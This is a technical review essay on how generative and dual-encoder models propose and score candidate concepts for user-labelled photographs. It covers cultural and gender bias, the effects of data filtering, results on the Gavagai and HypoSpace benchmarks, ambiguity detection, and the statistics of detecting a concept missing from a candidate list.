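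A generative model's answers can hide an association that its internal features still carry. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) describes tests of four models on more than 800 pictures of workers in 15 occupations. The workers' gender isn't visible, for example because they wear full protective gear or face away from the camera. When pressed to state a gender, the models tended to answer "male", even for occupations that people strongly associate with women. Yet the models' internal features for those pictures often leaned towards "female". A model like this, used to propose concepts, could list "men at work" for a set of pictures that shows no one's gender, and an audit of its answers would be misleading about what it represents internally.

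Balancing the training data can remove some associations. The SigLIP 2 paper measures how unevenly a model matches random objects with "men" and "women". For one size of model, the older version's preference was 35.5 points away from an even split, so it chose "men" for more than 85% of the pictures. After the training data was adjusted for gender, the figure was 7.3 points. The difference in Dollar Street accuracy between income groups hardly changed in the same models. This makes sense if rebalancing can weaken an unwanted association between things that are common in the data but can't supply missing pictures. The smaller SigLIP 2 models kept a preference of 17 to 20 points, and the measure doesn't cover occupations.

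### Whose opinions a language model gives

When a person writes an instruction instead of labelling pictures, a language model proposes the candidate meanings, which often concern norms. "Hide replies that are disrespectful to parents" could refer to insults and swearing, but in some families it would also include calling an uncle by his first name. Which reading ranks first probably depends on whose norms the model reproduces by default.

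Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models with the Integrated Values Surveys, which put the same questions to representative samples in many countries. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), all five gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the later models closer to that country's answers in 71–81% of cases, but didn't remove this default. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong shared default across another set of models. Automatically optimised prompts brought four of the five models tested closer to the countries' answers than handwritten prompts did, but the gains were uneven.

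Models' knowledge of other people's opinions is uneven too. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), the predictions were more accurate for richer countries and for countries where more people use the internet. National income explained only 11% to 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model. In *MultiGlobeQA*, every model answering from memory was 1.0 to 5.8 points more accurate on questions about high-income regions.

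Does using the person's language help as much as naming their country? The studies disagree.

- AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose 2024 experiment *Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarises, found that older models matched a country's survey answers better when the questions were in its dominant language.
- In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), naming the country reduced the total distance from American and Chinese survey answers by 18.7% with English prompts but by only 4.9% with Chinese ones.
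- In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), naming the country brought seven of eight models closer to the survey answers of six countries overall. The models were still closest to the United States, and did worse than expected for France.
- In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), which covered ten countries and seven languages, all three frontier models responded to the name of the country, but not in the same way to its language. The person's native language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and had no effect on GPT-5.4's.

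A developer who wants the proposer to consider a person's local norms should name the country, since changing the language can move the answers toward or away from those norms.

Some researchers doubt that such tests measure anything stable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) argues that even optimised prompts don't make a model take on a coherent cultural position, and points out that prompting made the bias worse for some countries in Tao and colleagues' data. If that is right, a developer who knows that naming a country improves answers on average still knows little about whether the next answer will fit the next person.

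### Too little data, the wrong filter or the wrong labels

Researchers attribute the gaps in image models mainly to too few examples, filters that discard useful ones, and test labels that reflect Western homes. Each would need a different fix, so it matters how much each contributes.

The link between frequency and accuracy supports the first explanation. But the number of pictures is limited by more than supply, because developers also discard much of what they could use. According to *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), pictures with English captions make up about a third of a random web crawl but a majority of popular training sets such as LAION-5B and DataComp.

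To isolate the effect of the filter, Pouget and colleagues trained SigLIP models of the same size on 10 billion pairs each and varied only the choice of pairs. They trained one version only on pairs with English captions, and another on pairs in all languages, with the captions translated into English.

| Measure | English captions only | All captions, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 50.0% |
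| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Finding the caption for a picture (COCO) | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Gap between richest and poorest homes | 32.5 points | 27.4 points |

A model trained only on English captions mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. Training on captions in all languages narrowed the accuracy gap between pictures from richer and poorer homes by 5.1 points, about a sixth of the gap. This may overstate the benefit to poorer homes, because accuracy fell on pictures from North America and Europe, which include most of the richer homes. The ImageNet score also fell, so developers who choose their data by ImageNet results will keep choosing English captions. Pouget and colleagues partly solved this by training on all the captions and then briefly on the English ones. The resulting model matched the English-only model's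 ImageNet accuracy and recognised slightly more landmarks.

Larger and more multilingual models haven't closed the rest of the gap. SigLIP 2's developers followed Pouget and colleagues' advice and trained on a mixture of English and other languages, but they report that this did little or nothing to narrow the difference between income groups. The filter also can't be the only cause, because *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its encoder, which was trained without captions, performs 23% worse for the lowest income group than for the highest.

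Labels may account for part of the remaining gap. DeVries and colleagues noticed that in Dollar Street, "refrigerators" in poorer homes are sometimes pots used to keep things cool. A model that answers "pot" is arguably right but is scored as wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) tested this idea by replacing object names with descriptions of what people use the objects for. CLIP's picture-text similarity then varied less with income, and it no longer varied with income when the researchers combined name and function. Similarity rose most for poorer homes. But descriptions of function alone made the model worse at retrieving the right picture, since many objects share a function. Similar scores across incomes also don't guarantee equal accuracy.

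A person who labels a clay pot "fridge" isn't making a mistake, so a candidate list should contain "something that keeps food cool" as well as "refrigerator". A proposer can easily supply that description, and a scorer can handle it better than the accuracy figures for "refrigerator" suggest.

### When a country's name brings a stereotype

Critics of cultural prompting object that it replaces the model's default with a stereotype of the country. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, an audit of three frontier models, gives an example. On average, the models' advice was more individualist than the survey answers, most of all for Nigeria. For Japan, though, it was more collectivist than present-day Japanese answers, which the researchers attribute to traditional stereotypes.

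Prompts that name a country also tend to produce depictions of its majority group. *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) had models write stories for different countries. In the Indian stories, 89% of the names were Hindi or Sanskrit in origin, such as Priya and Rohan, although India has more than 700 linguistic communities. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), models underestimated how much people within a group differ. Their simulated respondents varied far less in life satisfaction than real people do, although the models largely preserved the relationship between well-being and income.

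Image generators have the same problem. *GeoDiv* (2026) analysed images from four generators, covering ten kinds of object and place in 16 countries. The images consistently showed India, Nigeria and Colombia as poor and badly maintained, and newer generators produced less varied images than older ones. A developer who uses generated images to check a candidate such as "a house in Nigeria" would therefore test the scorer mainly on the stereotype.

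Adding many cultural terms to a captioning system's concept list can make its captions worse, because a longer list makes it harder for the system to select the right concept. *CONCAP* (2025) describes a system that retrieves relevant concepts from a fixed list before it writes a caption. Adding culturally specific terms to the list lowered the captions' score by 1.7 points on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. Giving the system the right concepts for each picture instead raised the score from 13.9 to 17.9.

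### Breakfast in Leeds and Chennai

DeVries and colleagues note that an Indian wedding looks very different from an American one. Breakfasts also look different from place to place. Suppose a person in Leeds and a person in Chennai sort the same 20 photographs, five each of four different meals, into "breakfast" and "not breakfast", going by what they eat at home. One scorer recognises only Western breakfasts, and another recognises breakfasts from anywhere.

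| Meal | Label in Leeds | Label in Chennai | Western scorer | Broader scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fried eggs and toast | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Idli (steamed rice cakes) with lentil stew | no | yes | no | yes |
| Roast chicken | no | no | no | no |
| Biryani | no | no | no | no |

With the Western scorer, "breakfast" contradicts none of the labels from Leeds and ten of those from Chennai, so the system keeps the concept for the person in Leeds and drops it for the person in Chennai, although both meant the same English word. If two of the plates of biryani come with yoghurt, "white food" contradicts only two of the Chennai labels, so it passes and may appear at the top of her list instead.

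The broader scorer doesn't solve the problem. "Breakfast" now contradicts five labels from each person, more than the limit of three, so the system drops it for both. The scorer correctly recognizes what people somewhere eat for breakfast, but each person meant something narrower. The candidates that fit are "British breakfast" and "South Indian breakfast", and the list must include both because the system can't tell from the photographs which one a person will mean.

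A system might save space by looking up the person's country and asking the proposer for an Indian breakfast. Given the evidence on names, the proposer may well suggest parathas, a flatbread common in the north, and the person in Chennai would again not find her concept. It is safer to use the country to add candidates and the labels to choose among them. Her five pictures of idli would then immediately rule out "North Indian breakfast".

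### Why averages mislead

Random errors in labels or scores tend to cancel out as a person labels more pictures, but errors that depend on the person's kitchen, language or family don't, because they recur in every picture the person supplies. With ten times as many photographs from Chennai, the Western scorer would still get "breakfast" wrong on half of them.

Averaging over users hides the same errors in another way. As before, an extra question is worth its cost $c$ when $mL > c$, where $m$ is the share of lists without the intended concept and $L$ is the cost of a mistake. Suppose the concept is missing for 2% of lists among nine tenths of the users and for 30% among the rest. The average is

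$$0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.30=0.048.$$

If a mistake is ten times as bad for the user as being asked a question, the average gives $mL = 0.48c$, so a developer who relies on it would build a system that never asks. For the smaller group, $mL$ is $3c$, so guessing is on average three times as bad for its members as asking. A benchmark whose users or pictures come mostly from the larger group would give an estimate of $m$ even closer to 2%. The developer therefore has to estimate $m$ separately for each country, language and income group that the system serves, and the groups for which this matters most often have the fewest labelled pictures to estimate it from.

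## Whether newer generative models propose the right candidates

Newer generative models avoid some weaknesses of dual encoders, such as failing to tell left from right when scoring images against text. But accurate vision isn't enough to propose the right concept. The model also has to work out which of the many true things about a picture the person could have had in mind.

### The Gavagai Benchmark

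Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima test this ability in *What Makes a Gavagai?* The title comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine's point that an unknown word spoken near a rabbit could refer to the rabbit, a part of it or some other feature of the scene. In each episode of the benchmark, a model sees one picture that fits an unnamed concept (the positive) and a few that don't (the negatives), then has to judge whether new pictures fit.

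Let $\mathcal V(I)$ be the attributes of a picture $I$, such as "horse-shaped", "woolly" and "striped". A hypothesis $h$ is a set of attributes, and a picture fits it if it has all of them. After a positive $I^+$ and negatives $I^-_1,\dots,I^-_J$, the surviving hypotheses are

$$\mathcal H=\{\,h\subseteq\mathcal V(I^+) : h\neq\emptyset \text{ and } h\nsubseteq\mathcal V(I^-_j)\text{ for every } j\,\}.$$

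A negative example therefore rules out a hypothesis only if the example has every attribute in the hypothesis. A woolly striped horse fits seven hypotheses. If the negative is a woolly striped pig, it rules out "woolly", "striped" and "woolly and striped", which leaves "horse", "woolly horse", "striped horse" and "woolly striped horse". The model doesn't have to choose among these to classify a woolly spotted dog, because the dog fits none of them. But a scaly spotted horse fits only "horse", so to classify it the model has to decide between that hypothesis and the other three.

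For the synthetic part of the benchmark, Ogata and colleagues assume that exactly one attribute defines the concept, so only "horse" remains possible. They used an image generator to combine eight animal shapes with five surface textures and five patterns, and kept the 1,103 of 1,600 pictures that passed a human check. From these they built 1,809 episodes, each with one to five negatives and eight new pictures, two of which fit the concept. The same positive and new pictures appear with different negatives, which determine whether shape, texture or pattern defines the concept, so a model that ignores the negatives can't get all three versions right.

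The score is balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on pictures that fit and accuracy on pictures that don't. Guessing at random gives 0.5, and so does always answering "no".

| Model | Without a hint | With a hint |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP embeddings | 0.608–0.615 | |
| InternVL3.5, 38 billion parameters | 0.584 | 0.617 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 0.551 | 0.659 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.605 | 0.671 |
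| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.714 | 0.886 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 0.748 | 0.904 |

The encoders received no text. A new picture counted as fitting if its embedding was closer to the positive than to the negatives on average, and this rule is too crude to show what the embeddings contain. Suppose similarity is the number of shared attributes, the positive is a woolly striped horse, and the negatives are a woolly plain pig and a scaly striped pig. A woolly spotted dog shares one attribute with the positive and an average of half an attribute with the negatives, so the rule wrongly accepts it. Even an encoder that recorded every attribute perfectly would score only about 0.67 on such episodes.

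### What the hint supplies

Without the hint, a model receives only the pictures and their labels. The hint adds that one hidden rule explains all the labels, that the animals vary in shape, texture and pattern, and that exactly one of these matters. It closes about three fifths of the gap between each commercial model's score and a perfect one. Both models evidently perceive most of the attributes and can eliminate hypotheses once they know which ones to consider. They do much worse when they must work out for themselves what the concept might depend on, which is the proposer's job. A person who labels photographs of desks can't give such a hint without partly naming the concept, although a developer who serves a single trade might be able to.

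But the hint also changes the question. If combinations of attributes are allowed, "horse" and "woolly horse" both fit the labels. The new pictures that fit the correct rule share only the defining attribute with the positive example, so the surviving hypotheses disagree about every one of them. A careful reasoner who weighted those hypotheses equally would reject all these pictures and score 0.5. The commercial models score above 0.7 without the hint, so they must already favour simple rules to some degree, and part of their gain may come from the hint removing a real ambiguity.

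Ogata and colleagues tested the two pieces of information separately on six open models. They started from a prompt that mentions only a hidden rule, then added either the three kinds of attribute or the statement that a single property matters. Gemma 4 31B rose from 0.631 to 0.656 when the prompt named the kinds, but fell to 0.593 when it said only that one property matters. Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 0.590 to 0.628 with the kinds and to 0.619 with the single-property statement, and it gained most from both together. InternVL3.5 38B barely changed with either, and the three smaller models stayed below 0.60 with every prompt. Also listing every possible shape, texture and pattern didn't help consistently. These results suggest that at least two models have difficulty finding the relevant kinds of attribute. Nobody has run this comparison on the commercial models, which gain the most from the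 full hint.

A model can also write its own hint. Ogata and colleagues' method, which proposes rules and checks each one on every picture, first has the model list up to four aspects in which the examples differ. Without any outside hint, the method raised the scores of all six open models by 4 to 14 percentage points, and two of the three largest did better with it than with the outside hint. Asking a model to reason step by step within a single answer was much less reliable, since it raised the scores of three models and lowered those of the other three. Writing the candidates down and checking them one at a time therefore seems worth the extra calls.

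### Seeing and eliminating

To find out why models fail even with the hint, Ogata and colleagues did parts of the task for them. They replaced the pictures with written attributes, either the correct ones or the model's own readings of each picture. In another condition, ordinary software used the model's readings to eliminate hypotheses. Finally, they gave the model the correct rule, so that it only had to apply the rule to a written description.

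| Condition (all with the hint) | Qwen3-VL 32B | Gemma 4 31B | InternVL3.5 38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 0.659 | 0.671 | 0.617 |
| The model's own readings, as text | 0.714 | 0.719 | 0.681 |
| Own readings, software eliminates | 0.828 | 0.793 | 0.718 |
| Correct attributes, as text | 0.777 | 0.849 | 0.959 |
| Correct rule and correct attributes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

InternVL3.5 reasons almost perfectly over correct text, so its main problem is perception. Qwen3-VL's main problem is reasoning. When the text names the kinds and lists the attributes, the only candidates are the positive example's shape, texture and pattern, so Qwen3-VL's score of 0.777 mostly reflects a failure to eliminate wrong candidates rather than to propose the right one. Gemma 4 has both problems to a similar degree.

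Combining evidence from several negatives is especially hard. Given correct text instead of pictures, Gemma 4 scored 0.954 when a single negative could rule out both wrong attributes, but 0.717 when it needed a separate negative for each. Software solved both versions perfectly, so a developer should probably leave elimination to software. This doesn't correct for a model that misreads the pictures, though, because each decision depends on several of them. Using the models' own readings, the software arrived at a single rule in only 45% to 70% of the episodes, depending on the model. None of these conditions included GPT-6.1 Terra or Gemini 4 Argon. Gemma 4 12B did worse with correct text than with pictures, so changing the format can itself do harm.

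### New species

The second part of the benchmark uses 297 species that biologists have described since 2025, so their names are unlikely to appear in the models' training data. Of these, 285 are animals and 12 are fungi. Each episode has one picture of the new species and three negatives from related species, with no hint. The closer the relatives, the finer the difference the model has to detect.

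| Negatives come from the same | CLIP | BioCLIP 2 | Gemma 4 12B | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phylum | 0.740 | 0.826 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.926 |
| class | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.944 |
| order | 0.686 | 0.763 | 0.846 | 0.829 | 0.822 |
| family | 0.652 | 0.730 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| genus | 0.654 | 0.682 | 0.734 | 0.757 | 0.762 |

The best generative models beat even BioCLIP 2, an encoder trained on pictures of organisms, but they still get about a quarter of genus-level answers wrong. Explicit hypotheses hardly help at this level. They changed Qwen3-VL 32B's score by 0.001 and lowered InternVL3.5 38B's from 0.734 to 0.654.

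Gemma 4 12B nearly matches GPT-6.1 Terra on the real species but is far behind on the synthetic animals (0.610 against 0.886 with the hint). The scores on real species are probably close because the new pictures of a species show other individuals with almost all the same features. Nearly any hypothesis that fits the examples gives the right answer, so the model doesn't have to decide which feature counts. The real-species half of the benchmark therefore tests fine perception more than the choice of a concept.

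Both halves of the benchmark score a model on how it labels new pictures, not on its hypotheses. A model can therefore succeed with a vague sense of resemblance, or write down the right rule and then misjudge a picture. The benchmark is good evidence that forming the set of possibilities is hard, but it doesn't measure how often the intended concept appears on a written list. Its concepts are mostly single properties of animals, and it includes no relations such as "mug left of laptop". It is harder than the desks in one respect, because a person with ten positives would already have ruled out whatever those ten don't share.

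### Asking the same model again

Researchers have directly measured models' lists of candidates on problems where a program can enumerate every right answer. *HypoSpace*, by Chen and colleagues, uses three kinds of these problems. A model has to find all the causal graphs that fit the results of some interventions, all the stacks of blocks that fit a view from above, or all the logical expressions that fit some genetic data. The prompt includes the model's earlier proposals.

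On small problems, the strongest models find nearly all the valid answers. With causal graphs of six nodes, GPT-5 found 99% of them, while the older GPT-4o found 7%. When there were 160 valid graphs or 125 valid stacks, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 found between 58% and 79%. Every proposal was valid, but some were repeats. Independent draws would also produce repeats, and 160 of them from 160 equally likely answers would find only about 63% of the answers. But these models had access to their earlier proposals, so they could have avoided repeating them. Newer models have since replaced all three, and larger problems may be needed to expose the same weakness in them.

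Asking more often doesn't reliably help. On the hardest logical problems, Chen and colleagues allowed three models three times as many proposals. Claude Opus 4 found 1.8 percentage points more of the valid set, GPT-4o found 1.4 points less, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 9.9 points less. Changing the randomness of the output made no consistent difference either. Their explanation applies to any proposer with strong favourites. If a share $\alpha$ of its suggestions falls on $K$ favourites, then $N$ independent suggestions contain on average at most

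$$K+N(1-\alpha)$$

different hypotheses. A proposer that makes 90% of its suggestions from three favourites produces at most five different concepts in 20 tries, on average, and 13 in 100. A concept that it suggests 1% of the time takes about 300 tries to appear with 95% probability.

Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, found the same waste when language models propose rules from examples. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, made the rules more varied and more accurate up to a point, beyond which the text became incoherent. Prompting with a different concept for each hypothesis worked better. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes another way to steer a proposer away from the hypotheses it produces most often. A model summarises the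 themes of the hypotheses so far, and the next prompt asks for features outside them.

### Asking a different model

Adding another model to propose candidates helps only if it omits different concepts. Suppose that each of three models omits the intended concept from 30% of its lists. If the omissions are independent, all three models miss the concept 2.7% of the time, but if the omissions always coincide, all three miss it 30% of the time.

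*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, suggests that the candidates generative models propose are often alike. It reports that a language model repeats itself when answering open-ended requests and that different models give very similar answers. In its best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and Jiang and colleagues saw only two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

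In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment with 15 newer models and object to that description. A river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 answers, but the answers also included 36 other comparisons, such as a sculptor and a pickpocket. They also note that Jiang and colleagues judged similarity against answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs passed the threshold for near-identical answers even when the two answers responded to the same request with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs pass it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

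Neither study compared the models with people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites one that did. Wenger and Kenett gave language models standard creativity tests and found that the models' answers were much more alike than people's.

In the metaphor data, most of the rare comparisons came from answers that offered several metaphors at once, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared in an answer that committed to one. Only five of the 15 models often offered several without being asked. If candidate concepts behave like metaphors, a developer who wants a list should ask for many candidates in one reply instead of collecting single best guesses.

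*HypoSpace* contains more direct evidence of shared omissions. On one set of logical problems, none of the seven models found a valid expression with more than three operators. Judging by the reported percentages, these made up about 37% of the valid expressions, so even all seven lists combined would have missed more than a third. When Chen and colleagues asked for expressions of a given length, four of the seven models found some of the long ones. Grok-4 found the most, 17%. GPT-5 found 3%, but its score on the short ones fell 14 points because it used fewer of its proposals on them. As with the Gavagai hint, the models did better on an overlooked kind of hypothesis once someone named it.

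### Readings that a model leaves out

An instruction can be ambiguous in the same way as a set of pictures. In *Ambiguity Resolution in Text-to-Structured Data Mapping*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Llama-3.3-70B for two interpretations of a request to show all Spanish-speaking gate agents and pilots. The model wrote two sentences that meant the same thing. When the researchers put a placeholder for a missing word before "pilots", it produced both readings, one with all the pilots and one with only the Spanish-speaking ones.

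They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, to look for what the placeholder had changed inside the model. One newly active feature seemed to stand for the start of a new paragraph or point. Forcing that feature to be active, with the original sentence unchanged, also produced both readings.

The model had what it needed for the second reading, since a meaningless placeholder was enough to bring it out. Hu and colleagues describe ambiguity as the result of concepts missing from the model's internal representation, but here a feature was only inactive on that particular input. In the terms used for image models, the second reading is left out by default rather than absent or unreachable, and better prompting can recover it. For most of their experiments, Hu and colleagues used a simpler remedy, putting two worked examples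 of ambiguous questions in the prompt.

That prompt states that the question is ambiguous, but a real system wouldn't have that information in advance. They therefore also built a three-step detector.

1. The model writes two interpretations of the question, whether or not it is ambiguous.
2. The detector measures the distances between the question and the two interpretations, using only features that respond to whole sentences and not to their individual words.
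3. A large average distance means that the question is ambiguous.

On AMBROSIA, a benchmark of ambiguous database questions, this method was right 86.25% of the time, compared with 77.75% and 70% for two kinds of ordinary embedding. The threshold was set where the two distributions of distances cross, apparently using the same questions the method was tested on, so accuracy on new questions would probably be lower. The data also cover only some kinds of ambiguity, a limitation stated in the paper.

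People's questions sometimes leave out much of what they mean. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean online forums, such as "How do I remove this?", and wrote an explicit version of each. GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the original questions and 57.6% on the explicit ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 48.5% to 56.7%. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. Stronger models guess more of what people leave unsaid, but the two strongest still scored 8 to 10 points lower on the original questions. The explicit versions often name the game or product in the picture, which gives away part of the answer, so misunderstood meaning doesn't explain all of that loss. Searching the web for the original question raised GPT-5's score by 7.6 points, less than the 9.6 points it gained from the rewording.

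### When the proposer is better than the scorer

Even if a strong language model names the intended concept, the common mixed pipeline still relies on a dual encoder to judge which pictures fit it. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Image Recognition in Vision-Language Models through Human-like Concept Guidance* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for naming what a picture shows.

1. A language model receives one class, such as the hammerhead shark, with a few others, and names a feature that sets it apart, such as a hammer-shaped head.
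2. The language model then has to pick out the right class from the feature alone. Its success rate becomes the feature's weight, $w_{ij}$.
3. CLIP compares the picture with a phrase that combines the class $Y_i$ and the feature $C_{ij}$, and the system adds up the results:

$$p(Y_i\mid X)\approx\sum_j p(Y_i\mid X,C_{ij})\;p(X\mid C_{ij})\;w_{ij}.$$

Here $X$ is the picture, and $p(X\mid C_{ij})$ adjusts the importance of each feature to that picture. The system beat earlier methods across 15 datasets. But the second step only checks that a feature separates the classes in words, so a feature can get the highest score even if CLIP can't detect it. This does limited harm here because each phrase also contains the class name, which CLIP may recognise without the feature. A person's candidate concept has no class name for CLIP to fall back on.

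Other studies confirm that the scores are a weak point. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that CLIP's scores don't reliably separate pictures that contain a given concept from pictures that don't. Text scoring also gives a number to phrases that no picture could confirm or rule out. According to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), language models asked for visual features of birds have supplied "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10". Good accuracy at the end of the pipeline doesn't show that the concept names are right, either. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a study in which random English words did about as well as concepts written by a language model.

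Improving the proposer hardly helps such a pipeline. A scorer that is right on 74% of pictures, like Li and colleagues' patch scorer on left and right, keeps the correct concept only about one time in five. If the proposer names "bag left of chair" 90% of the time, the person sees it 18% of the time, and a perfect proposer would raise that to only 20%. Keeping the 90% proposer but using a scorer that is right on 88% of pictures would raise it to about 71%. Stronger proposers may even make the mismatch worse, because they can write more specific phrases about relations, pairings and rare objects, which dual encoders score worst.

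The natural fix is to have a generative model do the scoring too. The Gavagai tests include a similar task, where the model is given the correct rule in words and judges a new picture. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.883, Qwen3-VL 32B 0.876 and InternVL3.5 38B 0.806. Since the models make errors even on easy concepts, such as whether an animal has tiger stripes, a good open model will sometimes misjudge enough correctly labeled pictures to remove the right candidate.

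A generative scorer also has to say how sure it is, because bare yes/no answers produce many ties. Asking the model for its confidence doesn't work. *Aperture* (2026), a system for satellite images that replaces CLIP with a generative model, reports that Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 98.7% of 35,200 answers. Its average confidence was 0.934 when it judged a concept present and 0.933 when it judged it absent. *Aperture* therefore uses the scores $z_1$ and $z_0$ that the model assigns internally to the words "yes" and "no", and computes

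$$p(\text{yes}\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_1/\tau}}{e^{z_1/\tau}+e^{z_0/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the result moves towards 0 or 1. Many commercial services don't expose these internal scores, so a developer who relies on one may have to ask the same question in several wordings and count the answers.

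## Whether a missing concept can be detected and supplied

Stronger proposers and scorers omit the intended concept from the list less often, but a developer can't tell from the list alone when it is missing. The developer can look for the omission by testing the labels, then ask the person for the missing concept.

### Three tests, cheapest first

1. **Compare on the stored embeddings.** Train a classifier directly on the embeddings and compare it with the best candidate on the list. This needs no new pictures and no new model. If the classifier predicts labels better, the embeddings hold something about the person's concept that no candidate captures.
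2. **Compare across features.** Train a classifier on patch features, or on another model's embeddings, which means processing every picture again. If it beats the classifier on the stored embeddings, those embeddings have lost something that the concept depends on.
3. **Check on new pictures.** Ask the person to label pictures in which things that went together in the original set vary separately, and count the best candidate's errors. This takes more of the person's time but no extra training.

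A classifier can outperform text scoring on the stored embeddings even when the concept's name is on the list, because the scorer may score a phrase such as "mug left of laptop" incorrectly. The two methods can also tie when the list is incomplete. Where pooling has lost the distinction between left and right, as in Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's cluttered photographs, both perform close to chance, and only the comparison across features would reveal the loss.

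Neither comparison helps if a wrong concept fits every label. In the rebuilt tank photographs, "bright" labels every picture correctly, so no classifier can beat it on pictures from the same source. Only pictures from another source can expose the error, and a developer who hasn't thought of lighting won't know to vary it. The safest default is a random sample of the pictures the concept will eventually be applied to, because correlations that don't hold across those pictures won't hold in the sample either.

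### How many labels the comparison needs

A linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 20 pictures, so the comparison has to use pictures it wasn't trained on, for example by holding out each labelled picture in turn.

With 20 labels, the comparison can never reject a candidate that survived scoring. Suppose the best candidate contradicts three of the person's labels, the most that the system in the earlier examples allows, and the classifier gets every held-out picture right. If the two were equally good, each picture on which they differ would be equally likely to favour either one, so all three would favour the classifier with probability 1/8. Meeting the usual 5% cutoff takes at least five such pictures, all favouring the classifier (1/32), but the system would already have dropped a candidate with five errors.

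Now suppose the candidate is right 85% of the time in the long run and the classifier is always right. To have an 80% chance of seeing at least five errors, the developer needs $n$ held-out labels such that

$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\,0.15)\ge 5\big)\ge 0.8,$$

and the smallest such $n$ is 44. A real classifier also makes mistakes. If it is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the candidate's, only the candidate is wrong on 0.15 × 0.95 = 14.25% of pictures, and only the classifier is wrong on 0.85 × 0.05 = 4.25%. They differ on 18.5% of pictures, and the gap in accuracy is 10 points. The usual approximation then gives

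$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.185}+0.842\sqrt{0.185-0.10^2}}{0.10}\right)^2\approx 112,$$

where 1.645 sets the 5% cutoff and 0.842 the 80% chance of detection. At five seconds a label, that is about nine minutes of the person's time.

The classifier also needs enough training labels. Probes trained on a few examples per class do only as well as CLIP's text prompts, so a classifier trained on the person's 20 labels may do no better than a mediocre phrase, and the gap would not show up. Patch features make this worse because dividing a picture into 14 × 14 patches gives the classifier 196 times as many numbers to fit. With few labels, a fixed rule such as scoring by position is better than a trained classifier.

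A person needs to label far fewer new pictures if the pictures break the right correlation, as the ten desk photographs with random lighting usually did for "bright scene". But if only 5% of pictures contain a conflict, as with the "happy" signs, ten random pictures contain none 60% of the time, and a single error would look like a labeling mistake by the person.

### Models that predict only through named concepts

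Researchers have run the comparison on a larger scale with concept bottleneck models. These models first predict named concepts, such as "black wings", and then use only those concepts to predict a final label, such as a bird's species. If a person corrects a concept that the model got wrong, the final prediction changes accordingly. These models learn to predict fixed classes from thousands of labelled images, whereas a person sorting photographs has only 20 labels for a private concept.

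Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the formal definition of a complete set of concepts. With $X$ the image, $Y$ the label and $C$ the true values of the concepts, the set is complete if

$$I(Y;X\mid C)\approx 0,$$

that is, if the image tells us nothing more about the label once we know the concepts. For a balanced yes/no label, there is one bit to explain. A concept that agrees with the label 85% of the time, whichever the answer, leaves about 0.61 of that bit unexplained. In the rebuilt tank set, "bright" leaves nothing unexplained, so by this definition it is a complete set on its own. Completeness therefore depends on the collection of images as well as on the list.

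Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept sets are the norm. Labelling many concepts is expensive, nobody can foresee every concept a later task will need, and models with automatically generated concepts still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks in their developers' own evaluations.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed concepts from complete sets. They cut a benchmark of 200 bird species from 112 concepts to 22, and a benchmark of 50 animals from 85 to 9. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

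| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 | Animals, 85 | Animals, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Predicted concepts only | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| True concept values, linear classifier | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 76.2 |
| Predicted concepts plus 20 unnamed variables | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

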